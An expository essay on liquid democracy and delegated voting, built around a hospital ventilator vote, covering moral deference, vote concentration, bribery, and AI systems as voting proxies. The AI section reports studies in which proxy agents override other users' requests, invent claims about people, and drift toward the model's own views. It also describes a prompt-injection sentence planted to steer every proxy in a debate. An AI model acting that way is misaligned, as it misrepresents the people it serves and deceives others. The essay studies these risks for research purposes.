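A hospital may also ask stakeholders dozens of yes-or-no questions and let each name one proxy for all of them. Cohensius and colleagues model this by giving each person a fixed rate of disagreement with the majority. With enough questions, nearly everyone who usually sides with the majority chooses the same proxy, the active voter who disagrees with it least, and that person decides everything. Cohensius and colleagues call this a "dictatorship of the best expert", but on questions of value the expert is only the active voter with the most conventional views. If the rates are spread evenly between zero and two-thirds and there are five active voters, the favoured proxy departs from the majority view on 11% of questions on average, against 21% for a vote among the five without delegation. With 51 active voters, delegation does slightly worse, at 1.3% against 0.7%.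 The quarter of the population who usually disagree with the majority choose the active voter who disagrees with it most, and they lose whenever the two proxies differ.

### Relying on another person's moral judgement

A voter who chooses the proxy whose values are closest to her own keeps those values and relies on the proxy's time or knowledge. If she doubts her values, she might instead give her vote to a colleague whom she considers a better judge of right and wrong. Adopting a moral view because someone else holds it is what philosophers call moral deference. Sarah McGrath (2009), in *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference*, separates pure cases from those where the other person knows more facts. A nurse who relies on a doctor's statistics does not defer in the pure sense. She would if she knew everything the doctor knew about the patients but decided, only because the doctor thought so,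 that age should not count. Many people find this odd, though they see nothing odd in trusting a weather forecast.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills argues that deferring to others on moral questions seems odd because the person who defers lacks understanding. In her example, Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but comes to believe that it is wrong because a reliable friend tells her so. Hills allows that Eleanor may know that it is wrong, but Eleanor cannot explain why or work out what follows for a similar case. If she gives up meat, she does not do so for the reasons that make it right. Hills does not object to advice that a person thinks through for herself.

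Paulina Sliwa's *In Defense of Moral Testimony* (2012) replies that people ask each other for moral guidance all the time, often sensibly, because self-interest or strong feeling may cloud their judgement. It would be disturbing if an adult had to ask whether slavery is wrong, but the fault would lie in not already knowing, and asking would be an improvement.

David Enoch's *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) argues that deference can be a duty. Enoch describes a series of wars that he first thought justified and later thought wrong, while a friend opposed each from the start. Enoch thinks he should follow his friend's judgement when the next war comes, because relying on his own would put others at greater risk of being wronged. Eleanor may lack something valuable, as Hills holds, and still have been right to listen to her friend, so the two positions can be compatible.

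### Whether anyone is a moral expert

Enoch's argument requires that some people judge moral questions better than others. Peter Singer, in *Moral Experts* (1972), thought that moral philosophers had an advantage because they know the concepts, practise arguing and have time to think. However, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), found that the order in which people read moral dilemmas swayed professional philosophers about as much as anyone else. This counts against the idea that training improves moral judgment in general, but someone without a particular prejudice may still judge better on questions where that prejudice matters.

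Recognising such a person is harder. Anyone can check a forecast against the next day's weather, but McGrath stresses in later work that there is no comparable independent check on moral judgements. A nurse who tests a supposed expert against her own convictions will tend to choose someone who already agrees with her, so she is back to choosing the nearest proxy. Enoch partly avoids this problem by comparing his friend's judgements with the views Enoch himself reaches later, when he is calmer and has had more time. Hospital staff could do something similar by recording their first reactions to hard cases and reviewing them months later, though their later views might also be wrong.

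The hospital might appoint moral experts itself, but Green-Armytage points out that someone would then have to choose who appoints them. He supposes that, without a reason to think otherwise, nobody is better placed than the voter to pick her proxy.

### From personal conduct to a ballot

These philosophers are mostly writing about one person deciding what to believe or do. Hills's objection is somewhat weaker for a vote, because a patient has more interest in a good rule than in the moral worth of each voter's reasons. Understanding still matters, since a patient who is refused the ventilator can reasonably ask why. But not every voter needs to have an answer, as long as the proxy can explain the vote and the people who delegated can question the explanation.

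Enoch's argument seems to fit the hospital, where patients bear the risk of a moral mistake. However, one ballot rarely decides the result, so a single voter who defers reduces that risk very little. If hundreds defer to the same admired doctor, her moral blind spots affect hundreds of votes, just as a popular proxy's factual errors do.

The purpose of the vote matters more than either point. If the hospital wants to find the morally right rule, deferring to a better judge might help. If it holds the vote because people with different values are each entitled to a say, a nurse who adopts the doctor's values gives up her own say and gives the doctor a second one. And if there is no right answer, deference can't reduce the risk of error. Pure deference therefore looks most defensible when a voter has a particular reason to distrust her own judgment. A nurse whose father is waiting for the ventilator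 might do well to let someone else judge, even someone whose values are not the closest to hers.

### Who answers for a harmful result

In the earlier example of a delegation chain, voters 5 and 6 delegated to 7, who delegated to 1, and the hospital adopted A by seven votes to two instead of B by five to four. Suppose the hospital later concludes that A wronged the patients it turned away. Voters 5 and 6 can say that they never chose voter 1, voter 7 can say that voter 1 cast the ballot, and voter 1 can say that the others supplied the votes. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands.

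One test is whether a person could have changed the result. Voter 7 could have done so by voting directly for B, and voter 1 by switching to B. Voters 5 and 6 could not, even if both had withdrawn their votes, because A would still have won five to four. But this test also clears voter 2, who voted for A and would do so again. In a large vote with a wide margin, it would clear nearly everybody.

It seems fairer to assign responsibility according to what each person controlled and could have foreseen. Voter 1 is responsible for choosing A, and voter 7 for passing other people's votes to someone who disagreed with them. Voters 5 and 6 are responsible, to a lesser degree, for how carefully they chose and watched voter 7. The hospital is still responsible for adopting the system and for the options on the ballot.

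How much proxies owe the people who delegate to them depends on what delegation means. In *Liquid Representation*, a master's thesis in philosophy, Voorbergen (2024) contrasts two readings. If delegation is vote-copying, as when someone in a meeting raises a hand because a colleague has, the colleague owes the copier nothing. Voorbergen thinks this is acceptable only in groups small enough for everyone to follow the debate and step in. If delegation is representation, proxies must be ready to explain their votes, including those that differ from what their voters wanted. People can hardly owe such explanations if they were made proxies without being asked, so Voorbergen suggests that proxies should first agree to serve.

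Long chains of delegation weaken this kind of accountability even when everyone behaves well. In Voorbergen's example, two people delegate their votes on healthcare to the same proxy, the first because of the proxy's stance on abortion and the second because of the proxy's medical experience. The proxy passes both votes to an activist who shares the stance but lacks the medical experience that the second voter wanted. Voorbergen calls this "transitive delegation drift". LiquidFeedback's developers expect proxies to feel responsible for the votes they pass on, but a proxy whose voters want different things cannot satisfy them all with one choice. The second voter can withdraw her vote if she notices that it was passed on.

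Valsangiacomo (2021), in *Political Representation in Liquid Democracy*, relies less on monitoring. She argues that voters should focus on choosing proxies who already share their aims and act from conviction, which leaves less need to threaten them with recall. This fits the choice of a nearest proxy, but it works best for the first link in a chain, the only one the voter chooses. Valsangiacomo also reports a middle position from Blum and Zuber (2016), in *Liquid Democracy: Potentials, Problems, and Perspectives*. They want proxies both to carry out their voters' wishes and to use their own judgement, and they let voters decide when a conflict has become intolerable.

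### Delegation as equal standing

Blum and Zuber also defend liquid democracy with an argument that doesn't depend on there being a right answer. As Dhillon and colleagues summarise it, representative democracy creates two classes of citizen, those who vote on policy and those who may only vote for representatives. In a liquid democracy, everyone has the same right to vote on policy, and people delegate only if they choose to.

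Direct voting gives everyone that right too, but it favours people with time to use it. The Association for Interactive Democracy's *Transitive Delegations in LiquidFeedback* (2012) presents delegation as a way to avoid discriminating against those who lack the time or ability to vote on every issue. Green-Armytage similarly argues that a society is less democratic if only people with enough leisure or education can cast meaningful votes. A nurse on night shifts who cannot attend the hospital's meetings can still have her values counted by delegating her vote to someone who shares them and can attend.

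Equal voting rights do not produce equal influence, however. Voter 1 cast four of the nine votes, while voters 5 and 6 helped to defeat the rule they wanted. Defenders can answer that voter 1 held those votes only as long as the others allowed, which makes the inequality easier to justify than a fixed privilege. That answer depends on people having a proxy worth choosing, and being able to see where their votes have gone and take them back in time. Delegation offers no advantage over direct voting to a stakeholder whose views nobody else shares, and neither helps next year's patients, who have no votes.

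## Concentration of votes and pressure on proxies

Voter 1 cast four of the nine ventilator votes because voter 7, who held two other people's votes, chose voter 1 as a proxy. In a large organisation, the same process can leave one proxy with hundreds of votes, and anyone who wants to change the result then knows to approach that proxy.

### Why votes pile up

People tend to choose proxies who already look popular. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025), a paper on online organisations, notes that proxies with early support or high visibility attract more votes whether or not they share their voters' views.

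Li and Pournaras simulated how votes concentrate on proxies, using a vote on part of the town budget in Aarau, Switzerland, for which 222 voters had also filled in a survey. In the simulation, the less expert half of these voters delegated to the most expert tenth, preferring people of similar age, district and politics. When nobody could see earlier delegations, the most popular proxy was the first choice of 14% of those delegating. When people delegated one after another, saw who was ahead and were strongly drawn to popular proxies, the figure was 64%. Nobody has measured how strongly popularity attracts people in real delegation. Li and Pournaras took a plausible range from studies of other online networks, and the 64% assumes a value at the top of that range.

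Chains of delegation concentrate votes further, because a proxy who delegates passes on all the votes they hold. In a separate simulation with 150 voters, proxies could delegate to more popular proxies. Almost all the votes ended up with one person when delegations were visible, but the largest share was about 24% when they were hidden.

Delegations can also continue after the people who made them lose interest. In LiquidFeedback, a proxy keeps the vote of a member who stops paying attention, unless the member's general delegation expires.

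*Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* argues that these worries overstate a proxy's power, since anyone along a chain may decide to vote directly. If everyone votes directly with probability *p*, a proxy who votes can expect to cast

1 + Σ(1 − *p*)ᵈ

votes, where the sum runs over all the people whose chains lead to the proxy and *d* is each person's number of steps away. With *p* at one half, a single chain of 10,000 people delivers only about one extra vote. But if the same 10,000 people all name the proxy directly, the proxy can expect to cast 5,001 votes. The protection also weakens when few people vote. With *p* at 5%, the long chain gives the proxy about 20 votes and the direct delegations about 9,500.

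### What a voting weight is worth

Voting weight is a poor measure of power. The Banzhaf index, which dates from 1965, measures how often a voter can decide the result. When *n* people vote, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible combinations of yes and no votes by the other voters, and the index is the share of these in which the voter's own choice determines whether the proposal passes.

In the ventilator vote, voter 1 cast four votes and five other people cast one each. Those five can vote in 2⁵ = 32 ways. Voter 1 decides the result in 30 of them, all except the two in which the other five agree, so the index is 94%. Each of the five decides in only two of the 32 cases. The table gives the index for one proxy among nine votes when everyone else who votes has a single vote and five votes are needed to win:

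| Votes held by the proxy | Proxy's Banzhaf index | Index of each other person casting a ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 55% | 23% |
| 3 | 78% | 16% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% |

When a majority of nine votes is needed, a proxy who holds five decides every outcome, and the other four votes have no effect. But the proxy gains most of that power before getting the fifth vote.

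Extra votes can also add no power. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which three people hold five, four and one votes. If a proposal needs more than half of the ten votes, the person with five needs the support of one of the others, and either is enough. The person with four votes therefore has the same power as the person with one.

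### Super-voters in the German Pirate Party

Kling and colleagues analysed daily copies of the Pirate Party's LiquidFeedback database from August 2010 to November 2013. The data cover 13,836 users, 14,964 delegations and 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals.

Most voters held no delegated votes, and only 38 ever held more than 100. The inequality grew over the period, while delegation between pairs of members became rarer. Shared opinions explain little of this pattern. Before delegating, members had voted the same way as their future proxy on 61% of proposals, compared with 51% for two members picked at random, so the model in which voters choose the proxy with the nearest views fits the party badly. Proxies voted a median of 64 times, compared with 42 for members who had delegated.

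When Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes, 84.9% of the results stayed the same. They also compared the potential and exercised power of heavily backed proxies, whom they call super-voters. A proxy had potential power in a vote if their ballot could decide it, and exercised that power if the result would have been different without them. On average, exercised power was about a third of potential power. Super-voters were also more likely than others to side with the majority.

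Kling and colleagues conclude that these members used their power wisely, perhaps because their votes were public and their supporters could withdraw at any time. The evidence for restraint is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A proxy who tossed a coin in every vote they could decide would reverse the result half the time, so reversing a third of the results is only a modest departure from chance. Most members also approved most proposals, so proxies would often have agreed with the majority even without restraint. Kling and colleagues also warn that proxies who have not abused their power so far may do so later.

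The data also showed that the Banzhaf index understated how often heavily backed proxies could decide a vote. The index treats each person's vote as an independent coin toss, but members approved about 71% of proposals on average, close to the two-thirds that proposals typically needed. Results therefore often fell near the threshold, where a large weight matters most. A modified index, which assumes that voters share a usually favourable opinion of each proposal, gave better predictions.

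Delegation changed few results, but it damaged trust in the system. After a party congress in 2011, members argued about whether a platform with super-voters was democratic, and many stopped using it.

### A district where hardly anyone delegated

The district of Friesland in northern Germany opened a LiquidFeedback platform to its residents in November 2012. The council promised to discuss, but not necessarily adopt, every proposal that won a vote. More than 80,000 people were eligible. *LiquidFriesland endgültig am Ende* (Eisel, 2015), a critical article that quotes the district's own evaluation, reports that 583 had registered by August 2015 and 382 had used the platform at least once. In the final year of data, no vote drew more than 19 people. Participedia's *LiquidFriesland* adds that residents hardly used delegation.

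Jan Behrens, one of the software's developers, disputes that low participation means failure. In *Liquid Democracy for Civic Participation* (2014), he describes the platform as an extra channel to the council that was never meant to represent the whole population. Its verified accounts at least prevented a few vocal residents from looking like many. In his list of votes up to June 2014, one vote had 104 participants and the others had 50 or fewer.

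In *Measuring policy effects*, Schwanholz, Zinser and Hindemith (2021) followed 80 proposals that had won votes on LiquidFeedback platforms in Friesland and three towns elsewhere in Lower Saxony. Councils adopted 24, rejected 15 and gave an unclear answer to 35. The fate of the other six could not be traced. Most of the platforms closed for lack of participation.

Friesland had no super-voters, but its experience counts against the hope that people too busy to vote will delegate instead. Low turnout also means that a proxy needs few votes to decide the outcome. In a vote with 19 ballots, a proxy with ten of them would have decided for a district of tens of thousands of people.

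### One vote per token

The largest data set on delegation comes from decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run mainly on blockchain software and usually have no central management. Members typically get one vote for each digital token they own, and anyone can buy tokens. A large voting weight may therefore reflect wealth, whereas under one person, one vote it has to come from other people's trust or from fraud. If the ventilator votes were tokens, a company could buy five of the nine and decide the outcome without being anybody's proxy. Token voting does stop people from gaining votes through fake accounts, since a person who spreads ten tokens over ten accounts still has only ten votes.

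In *What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?* (2024), Hall and Miyazaki examined 18 DAOs from 2021 to 2023, with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. On average, holders delegated 17% of the voting tokens. According to Hall's summary of the study, published by a crypto investor whose research team he advises, proxies voted on only 33% of proposals on average. More active proxies attracted more tokens, which suggests that voters knew something about them. But the people who delegated were mostly those who already voted often, so delegation did little to bring in the passive majority. Participation rose substantially where organisations built websites that made delegating easier.

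Hall plays down the danger of concentration because even the most powerful proxies usually hold a small share of all tokens. But when few tokens vote, a small share of all tokens can be a large share of the votes cast. At MakerDAO, which manages a digital currency, an average of 4.5% of tokens took part before October 2021, and the top voter cast 48% of the votes, according to figures in *Is there wisdom among the DAO Crowd*. Someone with about 2% of all tokens could therefore come close to a majority. Strnad cites a study in which fewer than ten token holders or proxies controlled most of the voting rights in 17 of the 21 DAOs examined.

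A hospital that gave each stakeholder one vote would prevent people from buying more voting weight. Proxies could still fail to participate, and a small active group could end up deciding for everyone else.

### Bribes, threats and redirected votes

A proxy with many votes is easier to pressure than the people who supplied them. In the ventilator vote, A won by seven to two, and voter 1 cast four of the seven winning votes. Someone who wanted B could have reversed the result by bribing or frightening voter 1 alone. If seven people had cast those votes separately, that person would have had to sway three of them.

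Li and Pournaras give examples from outside liquid democracy of pressure on identifiable people with decisive votes. After the 2016 American presidential election, members of the Electoral College received death threats, and two resigned instead of voting. In 2020, senior figures in the losing campaign telephoned the two pivotal members of a county election board, who then tried to withdraw their votes certifying the result.

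An attacker can also buy delegations from ordinary voters. The seller could normally take the money and not delegate as agreed, but a public list of delegations lets the buyer check. On Arbitrum, a blockchain network, people can openly buy delegated voting power for individual proposals. Li and Pournaras cite a 2025 news report of a user who spent about $10,000 to control the votes attached to $6.5 million worth of tokens, less than 0.2% of what buying the tokens would have cost.

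Changing who delegates to whom can be just as effective. If an outsider gets voter 7 to delegate to voter 8 instead of voter 1, the votes of 5 and 6 move as well, and B wins by five to four. In this case the interference happens to restore the result of a direct vote. An outsider might do this by persuasion or payment, or by controlling the website that recommends proxies.

*Controlling Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (Alouf-Heffetz, Inamdar and colleagues, 2024) examines how hard it is to plan such an attack. In its model, redirecting each delegation has a price, and the attacker wants to make a chosen alternative win within a budget. If every voter names at most one proxy and every ballot approves one alternative, an algorithm can efficiently determine whether the budget is enough. If voters may name several proxies, or ballots may approve several alternatives, the problem becomes NP-complete,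 meaning no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

NP-completeness offers little practical protection, because it concerns the hardest cases and a real attacker may face an easy one. Alouf-Heffetz and colleagues also show that the problem is manageable when there are few voters. For nine people, a computer could try every possible redirection almost instantly.

### Limits, expiry dates and hidden counts

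The simplest remedy is to limit how many votes one proxy may cast, which the research on accuracy also supports. The limit has to be low to make much difference. Among the nine voters, a limit of four would prevent the proxy from holding a majority but leave its Banzhaf index at 94%, while a limit of two would lower it to 55%. A popular proxy can also evade the rule by directing surplus supporters to friends who copy the proxy's ballot. The official weights would then look balanced, and voters would find it harder to see who was deciding.

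A limit also leaves some voters without their chosen proxy. Gölz, Kahng and colleagues (2018), in *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*, suggest instead that voters name several acceptable proxies and software choose among them to keep the largest number of votes held by any one proxy small. They consider a balanced distribution of power desirable even if proxies with many votes behave responsibly. The drawback is that voters no longer know in advance who will vote for them and have to follow several people instead of one.

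Expiry dates would remove dormant delegations. If voters had to confirm their proxy once a year, they would also have an occasion to check how that person had voted. People who forgot would lose their proxy. Eisel reports that in February 2015, only 322 of the Pirate Party's 5,380 members with voting rights had logged in to LiquidFeedback during the previous six months. If delegations had expired after six months without a login, at most 322 members could have kept theirs. *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* defends standing delegations because delegating saves little work if people must keep repeating it.

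To make popularity influence voters less, Hall recommends that websites stop sorting proxies by the number of votes they hold. This is easy to do, but voters can still look up the numbers. Li and Pournaras hide all delegations until the count, so vote buyers cannot check whether they got the votes they paid for, and attackers cannot see which proxy is most powerful. Famous people would still attract votes, and once the system publishes one round of delegations, everyone has a good idea of who will be powerful in the next.

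Secrecy also weakens accountability. If Kling and colleagues are right that public scrutiny restrained the Pirate Party's super-voters, proxies who don't know how many votes they hold may feel less of that pressure. They also can't find out what their voters want. In the Aarau simulation, Li and Pournaras measured how often pairs of projects came out in the same order as they would if everyone had voted:

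| What the less expert half does | Agreement with a vote by everyone |
|---|---|
| Abstains | 84.7% |
| Delegates to proxies who vote their own preferences | 82.5% |
| Delegates to proxies who cast the average of their voters' ballots | 90.8% |

Proxies who voted as they pleased represented the town slightly worse than a vote without delegation did. They tended to be older than the people they represented and cared less about projects such as a free clothes exchange. Casting a ballot that averaged those people's preferences solved this problem, but a proxy must be able to consult the voters to do this.

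### Backup proxies and fallback ballots

Absent proxies may be a more common problem than corrupt ones, given that those in Hall and Miyazaki's study missed two-thirds of votes. Li and Pournaras's system of ranked proxies and fallback ballots addresses this directly. They tested it by assuming that the 30% of proxies with the most delegated votes failed to vote, whether because of an attack or for some other reason. The table shows the share of all votes lost in simulations based on five budget votes in European cities, using samples of 2,500 voters:

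| What each delegating voter submits | Delegations hidden | Delegations visible, strong pull of popularity |
|---|---|---|
| One proxy | 26% | 49% |
| Ranked proxies | 17% | 43% |
| Ranked proxies and a fallback ballot | about 3% | about 3% |

If everyone who delegates also files a fallback ballot, the only votes lost are the missing proxies' own, however concentrated the delegations were. Proxies made up about a tenth of the electorate, so when 30% of them are missing, about 3% of votes are lost. If only half of those who delegate file a fallback ballot, the loss with hidden delegations is about 10%. Longer lists of proxies can partly make up for missing fallback ballots. In the Aarau data, losses without fallback ballots fell from 30% when everyone named one proxy to 8% when everyone named three.

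Fallback ballots help if an attacker frightens a proxy into not voting, because the votes return to their owners, but they don't help if a proxy takes a bribe and votes as instructed, because the proxy's ballot is valid and the system doesn't use the backups. They also wouldn't help if an AI model voted badly for everyone who had chosen it as their proxy.

In the Aarau simulation, losing the most popular proxies made the outcome more representative when everyone had a fallback ballot. Agreement with a full vote rose from 83% when all proxies voted to 88% when the most popular 30% did not, because more people's own preferences were counted. Anyone who could fill in a good fallback ballot might therefore have done better to vote directly, and people who delegate because they have no opinion cannot easily fill one in.

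The ballot also becomes more complicated. A nurse has to rank several colleagues, state her own preference as a fallback and check afterwards which of these counted. A hospital could make the fallback optional and ask only for a second and third proxy. It would need those extra names anyway if it combined hidden delegations with a limit on voting weight, because voters could not tell when choosing a proxy whether that person had already reached the limit.

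## AI systems as proxies for voters

An AI proxy is an AI system that argues or votes on behalf of a particular person. A nurse could appoint one if she knows nobody who shares her values and has time to vote, or because a colleague she chose may be asleep when a patient needs the ventilator. Current AI proxies run on large language models, so they can work from an interview or from things the nurse has written, whereas the linear preference models described earlier can use only the features that a designer has listed. AI proxies can also argue her case to other people or their proxies.

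### From interview to ballot

Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, describe a public website where AI proxies debate and vote for their users. It works in six steps:

1. The proxy interviews its user and keeps a written summary of their views, called its memory.
2. At intervals that the user sets, the proxy looks through the open debates and joins those for which its memory seems sufficient.
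3. It writes a short opinion in the user's name and may propose a statement for the whole group to adopt.
4. It ranks all the proposed statements.
5. The website combines the rankings by the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time and uses the size of the majorities to resolve any cycles.
6. Once a week, a language model picks out the action likeliest to have misrepresented the user, and the website emails it to them for review.

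Debates have no fixed end. When a proxy proposes a new statement, the website places it in the middle of every other proxy's ranking until those proxies reconsider. A debate always has a current winner, which would suit a hospital that may need a decision at any hour.

An AI proxy can also vote without debating. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for people who own shares through a mutual fund, whose manager normally votes for them. When the fund company Vanguard let investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible chose one. Under the proposal, a language model would estimate the probability that each investor supports a motion, and the fund would add up these probabilities, weighted by the money each person has invested. Suppose three investors own 45%, 35% and 20% of a fund, and their probabilities are 0.9, 0.4 and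 0.2. Estimated support is then 58.5%. If the fund first rounds each probability to a yes or a no, support is only 45%, and the motion fails.

Voters often choose a human proxy for the proxy's own views. In the ventilator example, the doctor voted on behalf of two nurses as well as herself, and she might have voted the same way if nobody had delegated to her. An AI proxy is supposed to have no position except its user's. A nurse with unusual opinions therefore doesn't have to settle for the proxy whose views are closest to hers, and her vote isn't passed along a chain of strangers. But a colleague has a reputation to lose, and may know something about intensive care that would change the nurse's mind.

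### Digital twins

In 2018, before the technology for software representatives existed, César Hidalgo introduced the term "augmented democracy" for a system in which each citizen has a "digital twin", a software agent that takes part in politics on their behalf. Parties bundle policies partly because few people have time to judge each one. A twin could evaluate them individually, so citizens would no longer have to accept a whole bundle.

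Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested language models as proxies for voters, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers had compared a total of 8,719 pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño and colleagues trained six small language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models usually did better than a rule that assumes people always prefer their own side's policies. They were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for graduates than for people without a degree.

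The models behind these twins were given the volunteers' age, sex, education, location and political leaning, but none of their choices. The result is therefore better evidence about predicting types of people than about representing individuals, and a twin that had interviewed its volunteer might do better. The models are also several generations old.

The predictions were more useful for estimating the views of the whole group. Estimates of the policies' popularity based on choices from only 5% of the volunteers explained about 30% of the variation in their true popularity. Adding a model's predictions for another 20% of the volunteers raised this to about 75%.

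*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the Brazilian study, extends twins to political parties. Each Swiss lawmaker gets an agent built from their legislative record, and the agents of one party debate to produce its position. The thesis also examines prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions to a language model inside ordinary text. A participant might submit an opinion on the ventilator that ends by telling the model to disregard everyone who favours a lottery. Every proxy in a debate may read that planted sentence, whereas a bribe has to reach each human proxy separately. Using opinions from a British experiment, Gudiño-Rosero tested how the success of such attacks depends on the balance of opinion and on the attacker's rhetoric. The proposed defence detects suspicious text, converts opinions into a structured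 form and trains the model to reason about them, which makes the model more robust.

### What voters tell their proxies

Even a proxy that faithfully followed its user's instructions would depend on what the user chose to tell it. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models this choice as a game between two people. The game can be applied to the question of how many days a patient may keep the ventilator before doctors review the case.

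Each person prefers some number of days, θ, and the language model starts with a default guess, μ, about what people in general want. If someone reveals a share α of their views, their proxy will on average report

αθ + (1 − α)μ.

The group adopts the average of the two reports. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between the result and θ, plus the effort of explaining their views. In the simulations by Chen and colleagues this effort is −ln(1 − α), which grows without limit as α approaches 1. If the default is 5 days, the game has these equilibria:

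| Nurse wants | Doctor wants | Nurse reveals | Doctor reveals | Result with proxies | Result if both vote directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 days | 2 days | 89% | 89% | 5 days | 5 days |
| 8 days | 8 days | 67% | 67% | 7 days | 8 days |
| 8 days | 6 days | 81% | 0% | 6.2 days | 7 days |

Opponents reveal a lot, because each has to counter the other. People who agree reveal less, because each relies on the other to do the explaining. In the second row, both people want 8 days but get 7. In the third row, the doctor says nothing and does better than in a direct vote, because the default pulls the result towards what he wants. Chen and colleagues prove that nobody in this game reveals everything, and that people on opposite sides of the default reveal more than people on the same side whose views are equally far from it.

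In the second row, each person loses 1 through the result and about 1.1 through the effort of explaining, so both still gain from using proxies if each would lose more than 2.1 by voting directly. In the model, people can withhold their views but not lie about them. If the group averages the reports, though, people could gain by exaggerating to their proxies, as they did when preference weights were averaged.

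### The pluralistic agents study

The way a proxy argues in a debate also matters. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, measured this in 5,947 simulated deliberations about AI safety. In each one, five AI proxies divided a budget among four priorities, such as ways of protecting privacy. A language model simulated the people the proxies represented. Each proxy sent one message per round, and another AI system, the Policy Writer, revised the group's budget.

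Anthis and colleagues measured influence by how closely the final budget matched what the represented person wanted. A match of 100 means the budgets were identical, and 0 means they had no spending in common. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25, 35, 20 and 20, the differences add up to 30. The match is 100 minus half of that, or 85.

Proxies had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state the percentages they wanted, and if they spoke later in the round. Whether a proxy relied on logic or on personal stories made no significant difference. Among models from five companies, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large had the least.

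A second run of 6,000 deliberations, using only Google's Gemini models, shows how large these effects were. The first two rows assume that each effect is steady over the whole range of instructions:

| Change | Gain in match with the final budget |
|---|---|
| Writing about 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Least cooperative setting instead of the most cooperative | 3.1 points |
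| Stating the preferred percentages | 2.5 points |
| Stating exaggerated percentages | 2.1 points |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 points |
| Using the most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 points |

A person's preferred budget scored 75.0 points for its match with their own group's result and 68.8 for its match with other groups' results, so having a proxy in the debate was worth about 6 points. Having a long-winded proxy rather than a terse one added more than half as much again, which is a large advantage from a setting unrelated to the merits of anyone's view. Exaggeration gained nothing over honest figures. Giving every proxy the same number of words and rotating the speaking order would remove two of the advantages.

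Anthis and colleagues then recruited people online, with quotas to match the US population, and analysed the responses of 746. Each person tried three processes in random order:

- **Direct discussion:** the person debated the budget with four AI agents playing other people.
- **AI proxies:** an agent interviewed the person and then debated for them.
- **Single AI:** one model interviewed the person and wrote the budget alone, also drawing on four mock interviews.

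Most people preferred taking part themselves. On a ten-point scale, average satisfaction was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for AI proxies and 6.1 for the single AI, which puts AI proxies a little over halfway between the other two. AI proxies did better on the questionnaires that followed each process, closing 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The remaining difference in fairness was not statistically significant.

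Participants generally agreed that their proxy had represented them accurately, and accuracy did not explain why they preferred direct discussion. Some missed having control, and another wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". Participants with less cooperative proxies were more in favour of being represented. Eighty per cent of participants were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Participants still changed their minds when a proxy debated for them. Their preferred budgets changed by an average of 13.9 points, compared with 15.4 after direct discussion.

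Nobody in the study debated with other humans, so the comparison leaves out the alternative that most defenders of democracy have in mind. In the direct discussion, participants had to keep up with four machines, which some found difficult. When Anthis and colleagues asked people to compare AI proxies with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly. The study also measured how people felt about the processes, which provides little evidence about whether the budgets themselves were any better.

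### A separate agent for each user

Proxies that serve their own users well can still produce bad results for the group. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single agent that acted for everyone. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios where users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for software changes, or a group order or booking.

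The single agent produced better group results than the teams in all four settings. With Claude Opus 5, it achieved 64% of the best possible value from the computing budget, while the teams achieved 30%. In the fully booked clinic, agents had to find slots for urgent patients and rebook the people they displaced. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the single agent succeeded 85% of the time and the teams 70%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the single agent succeeded 93% of the time and the teams 57%.

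The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams sharing the computing budget grew from four to sixteen. In the group orders and bookings, agents overrode another user's request in most runs, and more than half of the runs with Claude models contained invented claims about people, according to an AI judge that nobody checked against human judgment.

Simple procedures helped. Agents often placed an order before reading the other agents' messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read those messages. Claude Opus 5 then kept the user's request 73% of the time, compared with 46% in a plain rerun. In the clinic, the team did better than the single agent when given clearer instructions.

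None of these teams voted. A formal vote would stop one proxy from acting before the others had been heard, because the system would count every ballot before acting. It would not stop proxies from making up claims in the debate before the vote, and a hospital could hardly accept made-up claims from a proxy arguing on a patient's behalf.

### Drift towards the model's own views

An AI proxy can have something like views of its own, because a language model tends to favour certain answers unless its instructions are specific. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) distinguish a delegate, which predicts how the voter would vote, from a trustee, which judges what would serve the voter's interests. They generated 100 fictional American voters and had four models that are now old vote for them in both roles.

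When the models voted as delegates on questions where experts disagree, 57% to 65% of their votes matched the model's default answer, depending on the model. When they voted as trustees and gave most weight to the long term, 72% to 83% did. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The shifts were largest for Republican and low-income voters. On questions where experts largely agree, such as cutting carbon emissions, the same change moved votes towards the expert view, which was also the models' default. The voters were fictional, so there was no way to check whether the trustees had judged their interests correctly.

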